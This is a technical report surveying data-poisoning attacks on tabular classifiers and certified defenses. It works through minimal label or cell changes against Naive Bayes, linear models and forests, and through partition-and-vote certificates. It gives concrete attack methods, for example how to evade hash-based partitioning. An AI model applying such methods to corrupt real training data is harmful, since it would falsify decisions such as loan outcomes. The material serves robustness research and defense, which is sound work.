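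The more attributes a table has, the more likely the target is to have a rare value in at least one of them. Extra attributes may also make the model more confident by widening the gap between the labels' supports, but this confidence offers limited protection. If only three tuples with the predicted label share one of the target's values, three changes can reduce that label's support to zero, however strongly the other attributes favour it.

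Rare values also make the attack harder to notice. Only five of the 100 training tuples share the target's value in the third attribute, so if new tuples resemble the training tuples, lowering that value's count reduces the predicted label's support for about 5% of new tuples. Fifty of the 100 share the value attacked in the first attribute, so the 16 changes there would affect the support values of about half of new tuples.

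#### Smoothing the counts

Bian and colleagues use plain frequencies, but many implementations of Naive Bayes smooth them. The most common method adds one to every count, so no frequency can be zero. If each attribute in the example has five possible values, smoothing raises the required budget from 16 to 17 changes with two attributes, but the budget stays at two changes with three attributes.

Smoothing makes more difference if a count can fall to zero. Suppose two labels have 100 tuples each, the predicted label has matching counts of 1 and 50, and its rival has 6 and 6. If one cell change reduces the count of 1 to 0, the predicted label loses all its support without smoothing. Smoothing limits the loss to half, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

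This example also shows that the proof about the two moves no longer holds after smoothing. With one added to each count, the products to compare are 2 × 51 = 102 for the predicted label and 7 × 7 = 49 for its rival. Lowering once reduces 102 to 51, and raising once increases 49 to 56, so two changes are enough. Lowering alone would take four changes, and raising alone would take seven. Once a count reaches zero, the attacker can only lower a larger count, which gains much less. The greedy algorithm would therefore have to be modified to find the exact budget for a smoothed model. These calculations are original to this report.

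### The link to missing values

Bian and colleagues studied when an analyst can leave gaps in a table unfilled, rather than starting from attacks. In their opening example, an insurance company wants to predict which customers will leave, but one training tuple doesn't record whether the customer lives in the United States. If the model predicts the same label for a new customer whichever value is true, the company doesn't need to find the missing value.

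*Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (2020) calls a prediction certain if every possible way of filling in the missing values in the training data leads to a model that predicts the same label. The number of ways grows exponentially with the number of missing values, so training a model for each is usually impossible.

A Naive Bayes prediction is certain exactly when one label's lowest possible support exceeds the highest possible support of every other label. A label's support is lowest when none of the missing cells in its tuples match the target, and highest when all of them do. One label can be at its lowest while another is at its highest, because the missing cells belong to tuples with different labels.

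In the two-attribute example, suppose that 14 of the 30 matching cells in the first attribute are missing for the predicted label. Its worst-case support is then 0.6 × 16/60 × 40/60 = 0.107, which is still above the rival's 0.1, so the prediction is certain. With 16 missing cells, the worst case is 0.093 and the prediction is no longer certain. (Fifteen would allow an exact tie, which the test also treats as not certain.)

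This check takes O(*nd*) time, about as long as training the model on a complete table and predicting once. Counting how many ways of filling the gaps lead to each label is much harder. For nearest neighbours, *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* gives efficient algorithms for both. For Naive Bayes, the counting algorithm in *Certifiable Robustness for Naive Bayes Classifiers* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Bian and colleagues, takes O(*dn*^(*md*+1)) time. Even with two labels (*m* = 2) and three attributes (*d* = 3), this grows with the seventh power of the number of tuples.

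#### Why blanking a cell costs the same as altering it

To make a prediction uncertain, an attacker could delete values instead of falsifying them. The attacker would have to delete exactly as many cells as they would have to falsify to change the prediction.

Suppose altering *k* cells changes the prediction. If the attacker blanks those cells instead, one way to fill them restores the original table and another gives the altered table. The two tables lead to different predictions, so the prediction is not certain.

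Conversely, if blanking *k* cells makes the prediction uncertain, then at least one way of filling them gives a different prediction from the original table's. That filled-in table differs from the original in at most *k* cells, so an attacker could have produced it directly.

The argument doesn't depend on Naive Bayes, so the equality holds for any learner whose model depends only on the table. A certain prediction stays the same whatever values fill a given set of missing cells, whereas a certificate for *k* cell changes has to cover every choice of *k* cells. For example, the prediction would be certain with 16 missing cells in the second attribute, even though changing 16 cells in the first is enough to alter it.

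### Ten datasets and several targets

Bian and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten public datasets. The smallest, *heart*, has 918 rows and 12 features, and the largest, *creditcard*, has 568,630 rows and 31 features. They divided each numerical feature into five ranges, used 80% of the rows for training and drew the targets from the rest.

They compared the greedy algorithm with two simpler attacks. One blanked random cells until the prediction became uncertain. The other picked a random rival label and applied the two moves in random order. The greedy algorithm changed the smallest share of cells on every dataset, as the proof guarantees for a single target. It was also much faster than random blanking on most datasets.

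The attacker often had to change only a small share of the cells, but this share varied between datasets. It was much lower on *fitness-club* (1,500 rows) than on *winequalityN* (6,497 rows). In the four-dataset experiment of *Certifiable Robustness for Naive Bayes Classifiers*, it was much lower on *fetal-health* than on *bodyPerformance*. Bian and colleagues conclude that Naive Bayes is sensitive to data quality, but they also remark that the absolute number of cells was not small. Both can be true because a training table can have millions of cells. For example, 0.1% of the training cells is about nine cells in *heart* but about 14,000 in *creditcard*.

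The shares also depend on how the experimenters divided the numerical features into ranges. A range that contains few tuples becomes a rare value, which makes it possible to change a prediction with a small budget, so different ranges could give different budgets for the same data.

An attacker with several targets faces a harder problem. Changing one cell can affect every target that shares a value, so the smallest set of changes that works for the whole group may not include the smallest set for each target. Bian and colleagues prove that finding the fewest cells to change for several targets is NP-complete if the table has three or more attributes. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

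The proof turns vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a poisoning attack. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every line. Each point becomes an attribute value, and each line becomes a target that has the two values at its ends. Each of those values occurs only once among the training tuples with the predicted label, so changing that one cell removes the label's support for every target with the value. In the paper's example with six targets, one such change flips three of them. Finding the fewest changes that flip all the targets therefore means solving the vertex cover problem. The attacker can instead run the greedy algorithm for each target separately and combine the results, but this may change more cells than necessary.

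### Comparing cells, tuples and labels

In the example, the attacker needs at least seven label changes or sixteen cell changes to get the target misclassified. The table below compares four kinds of attacker, assuming that 20 of the 60 tuples with the predicted label match the target in both of the first two attributes, and that 10 of the 40 with the rival label match it in neither. The numbers are original calculations for Naive Bayes without smoothing.

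| What the attacker may change | Two attributes | With the rare third attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Any cells | 16 cells | 2 cells |
| All cells in chosen tuples, but no labels | 9 tuples | 2 tuples |
| Labels only | 7 labels | 1 label |
| Whole tuples, including labels | 7 tuples | 1 tuple |

A label change is powerful because it moves a whole tuple from one label to the other. If that tuple matches the target in both attributes, the change lowers both counts of the predicted label and raises both counts of the rival. Overwriting the tuple with a poison copy has the same effect, so the last two rows agree.

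With Naive Bayes, changing several cells in one tuple has about the same effect as spreading those changes over several tuples, because the model uses only the totals for each attribute. Changing both matching cells in one tuple lowers the predicted label's support from 0.2 to 0.1885, while changing the first attribute in two tuples lowers it to 0.1867. In the example, the attack that needs the fewest changes spreads its 16 changes over 16 tuples, because they are all in the attribute with the smallest count and each tuple has only one cell for that attribute.

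Concentrating the changes in one tuple matters much more for a random forest. In the loan table, an attacker can set the income, debt and years in job of tuple 1 to the applicant's values. Tuple 1 already has the label "repaid", so these three cell changes create a poison copy without changing a label. One copy is usually enough against a forest, so a budget of *d* cells in one tuple is usually enough too. For the datasets in Alparslan's experiment, that would be between 4 and 100 cells.

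Spreading the same *d* changes over *d* tuples would usually achieve far less against a forest. Each altered tuple would match the target in one more attribute but still differ in most of the others, so the trees could separate it from the target. Limiting how many cells can change in any one tuple would therefore protect a forest more than it would protect Naive Bayes.

In a larger table, the attacker must change more cells to attack Naive Bayes, but not to attack the forest. If the example had 1,000 tuples instead of 100, in the same proportions, the smallest matching count would be 300 and the Naive Bayes attack would need 151 cell changes.

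### Leaving the labels correct

Attacks that change attribute values but not labels are called clean-label attacks. According to *SAGE* (2026), they are harder to detect than label changes because each poisoned example still matches its label, so it passes an inspection that would catch a wrong label.

An unaltered label can still be wrong, though. Tuple 1 in the loan table keeps its label "repaid" after the attack, but its new attribute values describe someone who would default. Whether anybody notices depends on where the labels come from. In image datasets, a person usually assigns the label by looking at the image. In a loan table, the label records what the borrower did, and the bank has no reason to revise it when an income in the record changes. This should make clean-label attacks easier on many tables than on images.

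Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, designed a clean-label attack called StingRay for attackers who can change only some attributes. They call the attributes that an attacker can change the attacker's "leverage". The attack works as follows:

1. Pick a training tuple that is close to the target and already has the label that the attacker wants.
2. Change some of its attribute values to those of the target.
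3. Discard the result if it would noticeably harm the model's other predictions.
4. Repeat until the attacker's own copy of the model misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

They attacked an image classifier and three systems that use tabular data. Two of those three use a linear SVM, which, like logistic regression, separates the labels with a weighted sum of the attributes.

| System | Learner | Dataset | What the attacker changes | Largest budget |
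|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detector | linear SVM | 123,453 apps, 545,333 attributes | ten attributes in each added app | 425 tuples |
| Predictor of software exploits | linear SVM | 4,140 vulnerabilities, 72 attributes | attributes computed from Twitter posts | 20 tuples |
| Predictor of data breaches | random forest | 2,292 organizations, 74 attributes | attributes computed from blacklists | 50 tuples |

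In the second system, the attacker cannot insert tuples, because the list of vulnerabilities comes from public databases. They can only post about vulnerabilities already in the table, which changes some columns but not others. The label depends on whether a working exploit exists, so posts cannot change it. Similarly, the attacker on the third system can get an organization onto a blacklist but cannot change the organization's size.

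Suciu and colleagues argue that an attacker with limited leverage, who can change only some of the attributes, has to poison more tuples because the attributes they cannot change may partly cancel the effect of those they can. Copying more of the target's values gives each poisoned tuple more influence, but also makes it more likely to stand out or to receive a different label.

They tested this last risk for the malware detector, whose labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file. They modified harmless apps by adding ten features from a malicious target to each, then submitted them to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 modified apps whose originals VirusTotal still rated harmless, 89% kept that rating. An attacker could therefore copy ten features and usually still get the desired label, but about one poisoned app in nine would enter the table with the wrong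 label for the attack.

Backdoor experiments give a rough idea of how much more data an attacker must poison when the labels stay correct, although these attacks also place a trigger in the target. Pleiter and colleagues tested TabNet, a neural network for tables, on a forest-cover dataset and found that 37 poisoned tuples were enough if the attacker could change labels, while an attack with correct labels needed 121 for a similar success rate. On two other datasets, the attack with correct labels required about twice the poisoning rate. The ratios may differ without a trigger, because a targeted attack has to use the attribute values that the target already has.

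### Controlling a whole column

An attacker who controls one whole column can change up to *n* cells, at most one in each tuple. This is always enough against Naive Bayes without smoothing if, in every other column, some tuples with the rival label match the target. The attacker removes the target's value from all tuples with the predicted label, which reduces that label's support to zero, and ensures that at least one tuple with the rival label has that value.

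The number of changes the attacker needs depends on which column they change. In the example with three attributes, the attacker needs a budget of 16 cells for the first column, 21 for the second and two for the third. Smoothing prevents the support from reaching zero, but a single column can still have a large effect. With five possible values and one added to each count, an attacker who fully controls the first column can change the ratio between the two supports by a factor of about 60.

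A decision tree can be just as vulnerable. In the loan table, suppose the attacker sets the income of everyone who repaid to 34 and the income of everyone who defaulted to 60. Income then separates the two labels perfectly and no other attribute does, so the tree splits on income alone. The applicant, with an income of 34, gets the prediction "repaid", but so does everyone else with an income below 47, so the attack is no longer targeted. An attacker who controls a column has more than enough power to flip one prediction, but has to use it sparingly to keep the others the same. A defender who expects such an attacker needs a certificate that counts changed attributes instead of changed tuples.

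Few experiments on tables vary only the number of attributes that the attacker can change. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), the attacker changes only the most informative attributes, not the labels, and also modifies the tuples to be classified. The experiments use the number of attributes that gave the highest success rate, so the results do not show how success depends on that number. *Certifiable Robustness for Naive Bayes Classifiers* includes tests in which all the missing values lie in a random 20% of the attributes, but these tests measure only how long it takes to check whether predictions are certain.

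Suciu and colleagues did vary leverage in an evasion attack on images of handwritten digits, where the attacker could change 18%, 41% or 62% of each image. The attack succeeded significantly less often on the victim's model when the attacker could change only a small part of the image, but above a certain share the limit no longer mattered. It is not known whether poisoned tables show a similar threshold. For Naive Bayes, researchers could find out with little effort by running the greedy algorithm on chosen columns only, since the proof still applies if the attacker has to pick the smallest count from a limited set.

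## How is the smallest sufficient budget found for a linear classifier?

For Naive Bayes, a greedy algorithm quickly finds the exact smallest budget for one target. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for linear classifiers in general. Logistic regression and the linear SVM both produce linear classifiers. A linear classifier adds a constant, called the intercept, to the weighted sum of the attribute values, and assigns one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The two learners choose the weights differently.

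Gupta and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) study an attacker who can change only labels and does not know which learning algorithm will set the weights.

### A definition without a learner

Gupta and colleagues define robustness without reference to the learner, because the learner is unknown. Robustness is the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every label in the changed table and gives the target the label the attacker wants.

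A linear classifier that gives the target the label the attacker wants will fit the whole table once the attacker changes the label of every training tuple it gets wrong. The robustness is therefore the smallest number of errors that any such classifier makes on the clean table.

In the loan table, that number is zero. A classifier that predicts "repaid" whenever income minus debt is more than 16 fits all eight labels, because the difference is at least 44 for the four borrowers who repaid and at most 14 for the four who defaulted. The applicant's difference is 18, so the classifier predicts "repaid". A suitable classifier therefore exists before the attacker changes anything, but the bank may train a different one. A linear SVM that picks the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups also fits all eight labels, but it predicts "defaulted" for the applicant.

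### Why the exact number is hard to compute

One could try every set of label changes, starting with the smallest sets, but there are about 8 × 10²⁴ ways to choose ten labels out of 1,404. Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether the robustness is below a given number is NP-complete, so a much better method is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them. The proof for Naive Bayes with several targets also uses vertex cover, but for linear classifiers the problem is hard even with a single target.

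Their example is a triangle with corners P, Q and R. Each corner and each side becomes a training tuple:

| Tuple | P | Q | R | Side | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − |
| Corner Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | − |
| Corner R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | − |
| Side PQ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | + |
| Side QR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | + |
| Side PR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | + |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | − wanted |

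Assume that the classifier has no intercept. The target then gets a minus only if the weight of the last attribute is negative. As long as corners P and Q keep their labels, their weights must be negative too. The total for side PQ is then the sum of three negative numbers, which contradicts its plus label. So the attacker must change the label of P, Q or PQ.

The attacker can change only corner labels without needing more changes, because changing a corner's label solves the problem for every side that meets there, while changing a side's label solves it only for that side. Every side then needs at least one changed corner, so the changed corners form a vertex cover. In the triangle, changing one corner leaves the opposite side uncovered, so the attacker needs two label changes. Changing P and Q to plus is enough, because weights of 3, 3, −1 and −1 then fit the whole table and give the target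 a minus.

The same construction works for any network, so a fast algorithm for robustness would also solve vertex cover. However, the printed proof fails if the classifier has an intercept, which the definition allows. For example, if all four weights are 1 and the intercept is −1.5, the corners and the target score −0.5 and the sides score 1.5. This classifier fits the clean table and gives the target the label the attacker wants before any tuple is changed.

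The conclusion still follows from a different argument, which is not in the paper. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, point out that finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard. Any such problem can be given an extra column that is 0 in every training tuple and 1 in a target tuple. The weight of that column affects only the target, so any classifier can be made to give the target the wanted label without changing its training errors. The robustness then equals the fewest possible training errors, so computing it is at least as hard as the original problem.

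The difficulty comes from the number of attributes. He and Little's algorithm finds the minimum number of errors in time that grows with *n*^(*d*+1), where *n* is the number of tuples and *d* the number of attributes. With 150 tuples and three attributes, it takes at most 1.2 seconds. One could probably adapt it to robustness by treating the target as an extra point and discarding the classifiers that give it the wrong label. But with 1,404 tuples and 16 attributes, *n*^(*d*+1) is more than 10⁵³.

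### The exact program

For small tables, Gupta and colleagues compute the exact robustness with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the weights *w*, the intercept *c* and a number *δᵢ* for each training tuple, which is 1 if the attacker changes that tuple's label and 0 otherwise. Labels are written as +1 and −1. The program minimizes the sum of all *δᵢ* under three conditions:

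- *a*(*w* · *t* + *c*) ≥ *ε*
- *yᵢ*(*w* · *xᵢ* + *c*) ≥ *ε* − *Mδᵢ* for every training tuple
- *yᵢ*(*w* · *xᵢ* + *c*) ≤ *M*(1 − *δᵢ*) − *ε* for every training tuple

Here *t* contains the target's attribute values, *a* is the label the attacker wants for it, and *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the attribute values and label of training tuple *i*. The constant *M* is large (1,000 in the experiments) and *ε* is tiny.

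The first condition gives the target the wanted label. If *δᵢ* is 0, the second condition forces the classifier to get tuple *i* right, and the third only keeps its score below *M*. If *δᵢ* is 1, the second and third conditions swap roles, and the classifier must get the tuple wrong. The sum of the *δᵢ* is therefore the number of labels to change, and the solution also shows which ones. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of tuples, so for larger tables Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds instead.

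### A lower bound from small parts

The lower bound comes from dividing the training table at random into parts, solving the program for each part and adding up the results. The best classifier for the whole table makes at least as many errors on each part as that part's own best classifier, so the sum can never exceed the true robustness.

The bound can fall far below the true value, because each part may use a different classifier. In the triangle, the true value is two. If one part contains the three corners and the other contains the three sides, a classifier without an intercept can fit each part perfectly, so the bound is zero. If one part contains P, Q and the side between them, the bound is one.

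A linear classifier can easily fit small parts when there are many attributes. Gupta and colleagues used between 20 and 1,000 parts, depending on the dataset. Their largest table, Census Income, has 80,136 training tuples and 41 attributes, so 1,000 parts would hold about 80 tuples each. A linear classifier can reproduce about 63% of the possible labellings of 81 points with 41 attributes, unless the points are specially aligned, according to Cover's counting formula as quoted by He and Little. Most parts would then contribute nothing to the bound even if the labels were random, and real labels should be easier to fit.

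### An upper bound from many copies of the target

If a linear classifier gives the target the wanted label, the number of training tuples it misclassifies is an upper bound on the smallest sufficient budget. To find such a classifier with few errors, Gupta and colleagues add copies of the target with the wanted label to the table until the copies outnumber the original tuples by one, then train a linear classifier on the result. They do this ten times and keep the lowest error count on the original table.

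The attacker uses the copies only to find the classifier and doesn't insert them into the bank's table. Instead, the attacker changes the labels that this classifier gets wrong. The number of changed labels may not be the smallest possible, because training minimizes a loss used in place of the number of errors. Computing this number took less than two minutes per target on average, and computing the lower bound took less than four.

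### Results on fifteen datasets

Gupta and colleagues computed both bounds for every test tuple in 15 datasets. They also changed the labels corresponding to each upper bound, trained a classifier on the poisoned table and checked whether it gave the target the label the attacker wanted. The following four datasets have between 16 and 41 attributes. Letter Recognition contains only the letters D and O, and Digits Recognition only the digits 0 and 4.

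| Dataset | Training labels | Average upper bound | Average lower bound | Wanted prediction reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 80,136 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 87 | 33% |
| Loan | 11,200 | 3,548 (32%) | 111 | 93% |
| Letter Recognition | 1,335 | 38 (2.9%) | 0.7 | 55% |
| Digits Recognition | 1,404 | 11 (0.8%) | 0.03 | 17% |

The other eleven are one image dataset and ten versions of text datasets, with each text converted into 300 or 768 numbers. Their average upper bounds range from 3% to 25% of the labels.

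The bounds varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. On Census Income, the lower bound was zero for about 85% of the targets but above 500 for 5% of them. Some handwritten digits had a very low upper bound. For one 0, changing the labels of two other zeros was enough for a linear classifier to fit the changed table and classify the target as a 4. Other digits needed only one change.

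On most datasets the bounds are too far apart to show how robust a typical prediction is. For the average Loan target, the smallest sufficient budget is between 111 and 3,548 labels. Even the exact budget would need careful interpretation, because it differs in two ways from the quantity a bank would want to know.

### A high number can mean a poor fit

The definition requires the classifier to fit every label in the changed table. If no linear classifier fits the clean table, the attacker's budget must also cover the label changes that make one fit. Suppose the loan table gains two borrowers with identical attribute values, one who repaid and one who defaulted. Every classifier gets one of them wrong, so the robustness of every prediction goes up by one, although the applicant is no safer. By the same definition, even the prediction that the bank's model already makes would now take one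 label change to obtain.

Real tables contain many labels that no linear classifier fits. In their paper on relabelling, Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a larger sample of the same loan data, and it classified 79% of the test tuples correctly. If a similar model misclassifies 21% of the 11,200 training tuples, it makes about 2,350 errors before any attack, which is two thirds of the average upper bound.

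The text datasets show the same pattern. The relabelling paper and the earlier paper on removal by Yang and colleagues report the accuracy of logistic regression on nine text datasets with the same number of training tuples as in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. In one version of an essay-grading dataset, logistic regression was wrong on 2% of the test essays, and the average upper bound was 3% of the labels. In one version of a Twitter dataset, it was wrong on 30%, and the average upper bound was 24%. Across all nine datasets, the rank correlation between the error rate and the average upper bound is 0.90, so the upper bound seems to measure mainly how badly a linear classifier fits the data.

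Gupta and colleagues cleaned the labels with a nearest-neighbour method, hoping to make the tables more robust, but the average robustness they computed rose on only two of the 15 datasets and fell on the rest. They suspect that their measure does not match the nearest-neighbour structure of the data. Another possible reason is poor fit. Cleaning may remove labels that no linear classifier fits, which would lower the count without making an attack easier.

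A more informative number would leave out these errors. One could compute the robustness twice, once for each label the target might receive, and subtract the smaller result from the larger. The smaller result is the minimum number of training errors, because every classifier gives the target one of the two labels. The difference is the number of additional training errors needed to give the target the less favoured label.

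### A suitable classifier may exist without being learned

A low robustness value can also mislead, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist. The loan applicant has a robustness of zero, yet the SVM still predicts "defaulted". On Digits Recognition, the attacker needed about 11 label changes on average, but the classifier trained after those changes gave the target the wanted label in only 17% of cases. Many boundaries may fit a table after a few label changes, and the learner may return one that leaves the target on the correct side.

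The learner has less freedom if the attacker changes a large share of the labels to match one particular classifier. The attack produced the wanted prediction at least 93% of the time on all eight datasets where the average upper bound exceeded 12% of the labels, and at most 61% of the time on the other seven. Its success rate on Loan was high, but it changed almost a third of the labels, which would be hard to hide and would probably change many other predictions.

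On Census Income, doubling or quadrupling the number of changed labels by changing more at random sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy but did not make the wanted prediction more likely.

### Earlier methods for a known learner

An attacker who knows that the bank uses logistic regression can look for changes that affect this particular model. The two 2023 papers led by Jinghan Yang do this with influence functions, which estimate how much each possible change would move the target's predicted probability. Their methods rank the changes and add up the estimates until the total is enough to move the probability across the threshold for the other label. Retraining the model then shows whether the prediction really changes.

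In the first paper, Yang and colleagues looked for training tuples to remove and tested their method only on text. Depending on the dataset, they found a set to remove for 9% to 99% of the targets. The average set contained 134 to 569 training texts out of several thousand. Retraining without the set changed the prediction for 8% to 91% of all targets. In one case, removing a single film review changed the prediction.

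In the second paper, Yang and colleagues changed labels instead and included the loan data. On that data, their method found a set of tuples to relabel for 61% of the targets, and the prediction changed after retraining for 49%. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training tuples can always change a prediction.

When it found a set, relabelling needed far fewer tuples than removal. On the loan data without added label errors, relabelling needed 67 tuples on average, while removal needed 440 or 965, depending on the algorithm. A calculation that is not in the paper explains the direction of this difference. Removing a tuple takes away its pull on the weights, which in logistic regression is proportional to the gap between the tuple's label and its predicted probability. Relabelling also adds a pull in the opposite direction, so the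 total change always equals the pull of a tuple with a gap of 100%. If the model gives a tuple's label a probability of 90%, the gap is 10%, so relabelling that tuple has about ten times the effect of removing it.

Neither method guarantees the smallest set. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines how this kind of greedy ranking can fail to find the most influential group of tuples, even in ordinary linear regression. The size of a set that works after retraining is therefore only an upper bound on the budget needed against that particular logistic regression, and failing to find such a set does not prove that none exists.

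Gupta and colleagues compared their method with the relabelling method on their 15 datasets. The relabelling method found a set of labels to change for every target on only two datasets, and for just 19% of targets on Census Income and 8% on Digits Recognition. Their own method gives an upper bound for every target. When they counted each failure of the relabelling method as a change to the whole table, their method had the lower average on eight datasets. Counting only the sets it found, the relabelling method needed fewer labels on ten of the 15, although the targets it succeeded on may have been easier.

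On the Loan data, the relabelling method found a set for 60% of the targets, with an average of 42 labels, and reached the wanted prediction in 46% of cases. That average is below both the average upper bound of 3,548 and the average lower bound of 111. The averages cover different groups of targets, but a set smaller than the lower bound would not be a contradiction even for the same target. Logistic regression can misclassify the target while also getting thousands of training labels wrong, whereas the definition requires a perfect fit. The lower bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular learner will withstand fewer changes. For example, a bank's model could misclassify an applicant with a lower bound of 111 after 42 label changes.

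### Exact answers for a fixed learner

Finding the exact budget for one learner requires including how that learner chooses its weights in the calculation. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) encode every training step, the attacker's changes and the final predictions in a mixed-integer program. The solution is exact for a given starting point and a given order of the training data.

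This makes the program much harder to solve. For a linear SVM trained on 100 tuples, the solver could prove within an hour which label changes did the most damage only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. Sosnin and colleagues measured damage over a whole test set, but they explain how to adapt the program to a chosen target.

The smallest sufficient budget is easy to find for some learners. If an SVM without an intercept penalizes large weights strongly enough, every training tuple has the same influence on the weights, whatever its label. The target's score is then a sum with one term per training tuple, and changing a tuple's label reverses the sign of its term. The attacker can sort the tuples by how much they support the current prediction and change labels from the top of the list until the sum changes sign. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use this kind of shortcut to get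 exact results in polynomial time, whereas the earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred tuples. They apply it mainly to images and to very wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs. The shortcut is useful for a bank only if such a heavily penalized model still predicts its loans well.

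## How can a defender prove that a budget is too small?

A bank usually needs to know only that changing a prediction would take a larger budget than any the attacker could have, not the exact budget required. A certificate proves this. Trying every possible attack is infeasible because there are about 2.7 × 10²² ways to delete eight tuples from a table of 2,400, and no limit to the values an attacker could insert.

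The newest certificates computed on tables leave the learner unchanged. Sosnin and colleagues obtained them in 2026 for linear models on tables of 80 to 320 tuples. These certificates bound the damage an attacker can do to the model as a whole, not to one prediction. For larger tables, the defender can change the learner so that each training tuple affects only a small part of the model. The best-known way to do this is partition-and-vote, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020 and which later certificates build on.

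### One vote for each part of the table

Partition-and-vote has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training tuple, a number that depends only on the tuple's own values and label. Use it to assign the tuple to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let each model predict a label for the target tuple, and return the label with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting a tuple changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. For this to hold, a tuple's assignment must not depend on the other tuples. If the bank used row numbers instead of a hash, deleting the first row could move every other tuple to a different part.

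A changed vote can close the gap between two labels by two, because one label loses a vote and the other gains it. If the winning label has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂, the certificate is therefore

⌊(*v*₁ − *v*₂ − *τ*)/2⌋

insertions or deletions. Here *τ* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not.

Suppose a bank divides 2,400 tuples into 50 parts and trains one model on each part. For one applicant, 34 models predict "defaulted" and 16 predict "repaid". Eight insertions or deletions can at worst reduce the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the prediction unchanged. A ninth could produce a tie, and ties go to "repaid", so the certificate is eight.

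The same vote certifies only four replacements, because each replacement deletes a tuple from one part and may insert the new one into another, which can change two votes. A label change can also affect two parts, because the bank includes the label when it hashes a tuple. For attackers who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi assign tuples to parts without using the labels. Each label change then affects only one part, and a vote of 34 to 16 certifies eight label changes.

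The certificate holds for any learner, including a random forest, which a single poison copy almost always defeats when the forest learns from the whole table. Identical copies have the same hash, so they all land in the same part and change at most one vote. The attacker can avoid this by varying a value slightly, such as an income of 34.01 or 34.02, until each copy hashes to a different part. Nine such near-copies in nine parts that vote "defaulted" would probably be enough. By this reasoning, which is not in the paper, the split raises the number of insertions needed to defeat the forest from one to nine, and the certificate of eight could not be larger.

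The proof fails if the parts share anything computed from the whole table. Levine and Feizi found this error in code they had reused. It normalized images with constants taken from the full training set, even when a model was meant to learn from a small subset. There are many ways to make the same mistake with tables. If the bank scales incomes by the average of all 2,400 tuples, or fills in missing values with that average, one extreme tuple can affect all 50 models. The bank also has to fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.

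### The price of small parts

In the example, each model learns from only 48 tuples on average. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of small parts on three image datasets. Each certificate in the table is a number of insertions and deletions. At least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified against that many changes.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
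|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting makes up for much of the lost accuracy. On MNIST, models that were individually wrong about half of the time were right 93% of the time when they voted. Using more parts also raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of parts. But on the two harder datasets, the individual models became so inaccurate that the votes were closer and the certificates shrank.

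For small tables, even the largest possible certificate covers few replacements. With 50 parts, a unanimous vote certifies at most 12 replacements, or 0.5% of the 2,400 tuples. Ruling out a successful attack with five replacements, the largest budget that Alparslan tested, would require a vote of at least 36 to 14.

Rare classes cause another problem. In Alparslan's *creditcard* data, the labelled table contained only four tuples of the rarer class. If the table is divided into 50 parts, at most four models train on a tuple of that class and at least 46 train on none. The vote would therefore misclassify every target of that class.

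*Run-Off Election (2023)* improves the vote without making the parts smaller. A first round of voting selects the two leading labels, and then each model votes for one of those two, so models that first voted for other labels still affect the result. This makes no difference if there are only two labels, as in most of the examples here.

#### When splitting makes a prediction less robust

The certificate allows for the worst case, in which a single edit can change any model's vote, but some models are much harder to change. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used this to obtain larger certificates against label changes. For each part, they compute how many label changes its model can withstand, then find which votes the attacker could change to flip the outcome with the fewest label changes. With two labels, one can add up the smallest numbers of changes needed. For example, if each of the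 34 models voting "defaulted" needed three label changes, changing nine votes would take 27, and the certificate would rise from 8 to 26.

With this method, fewer parts sometimes gave larger certificates. For one strongly regularized model on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 label changes with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. An undivided model did even better in several tests. On CIFAR-10, it had some certified predictions at 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi could certify none beyond 500.

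A rough calculation suggests that the same would happen with logistic regression on a table. An attacker needs about 48 poison copies among 2,400 tuples to lower a probability from 90% to 50%, by the earlier estimate for a model with 11 weights. In a part of 48 tuples, about one copy would be enough. An attacker who has to change nine votes would then need only about nine copies instead of 48. The estimate is crude for such small parts, but it makes sense that the number would fall. Splitting helps protect a learner that a single tuple can mislead, such as a random forest, but can make a learner that averages over the whole table easier to poison.

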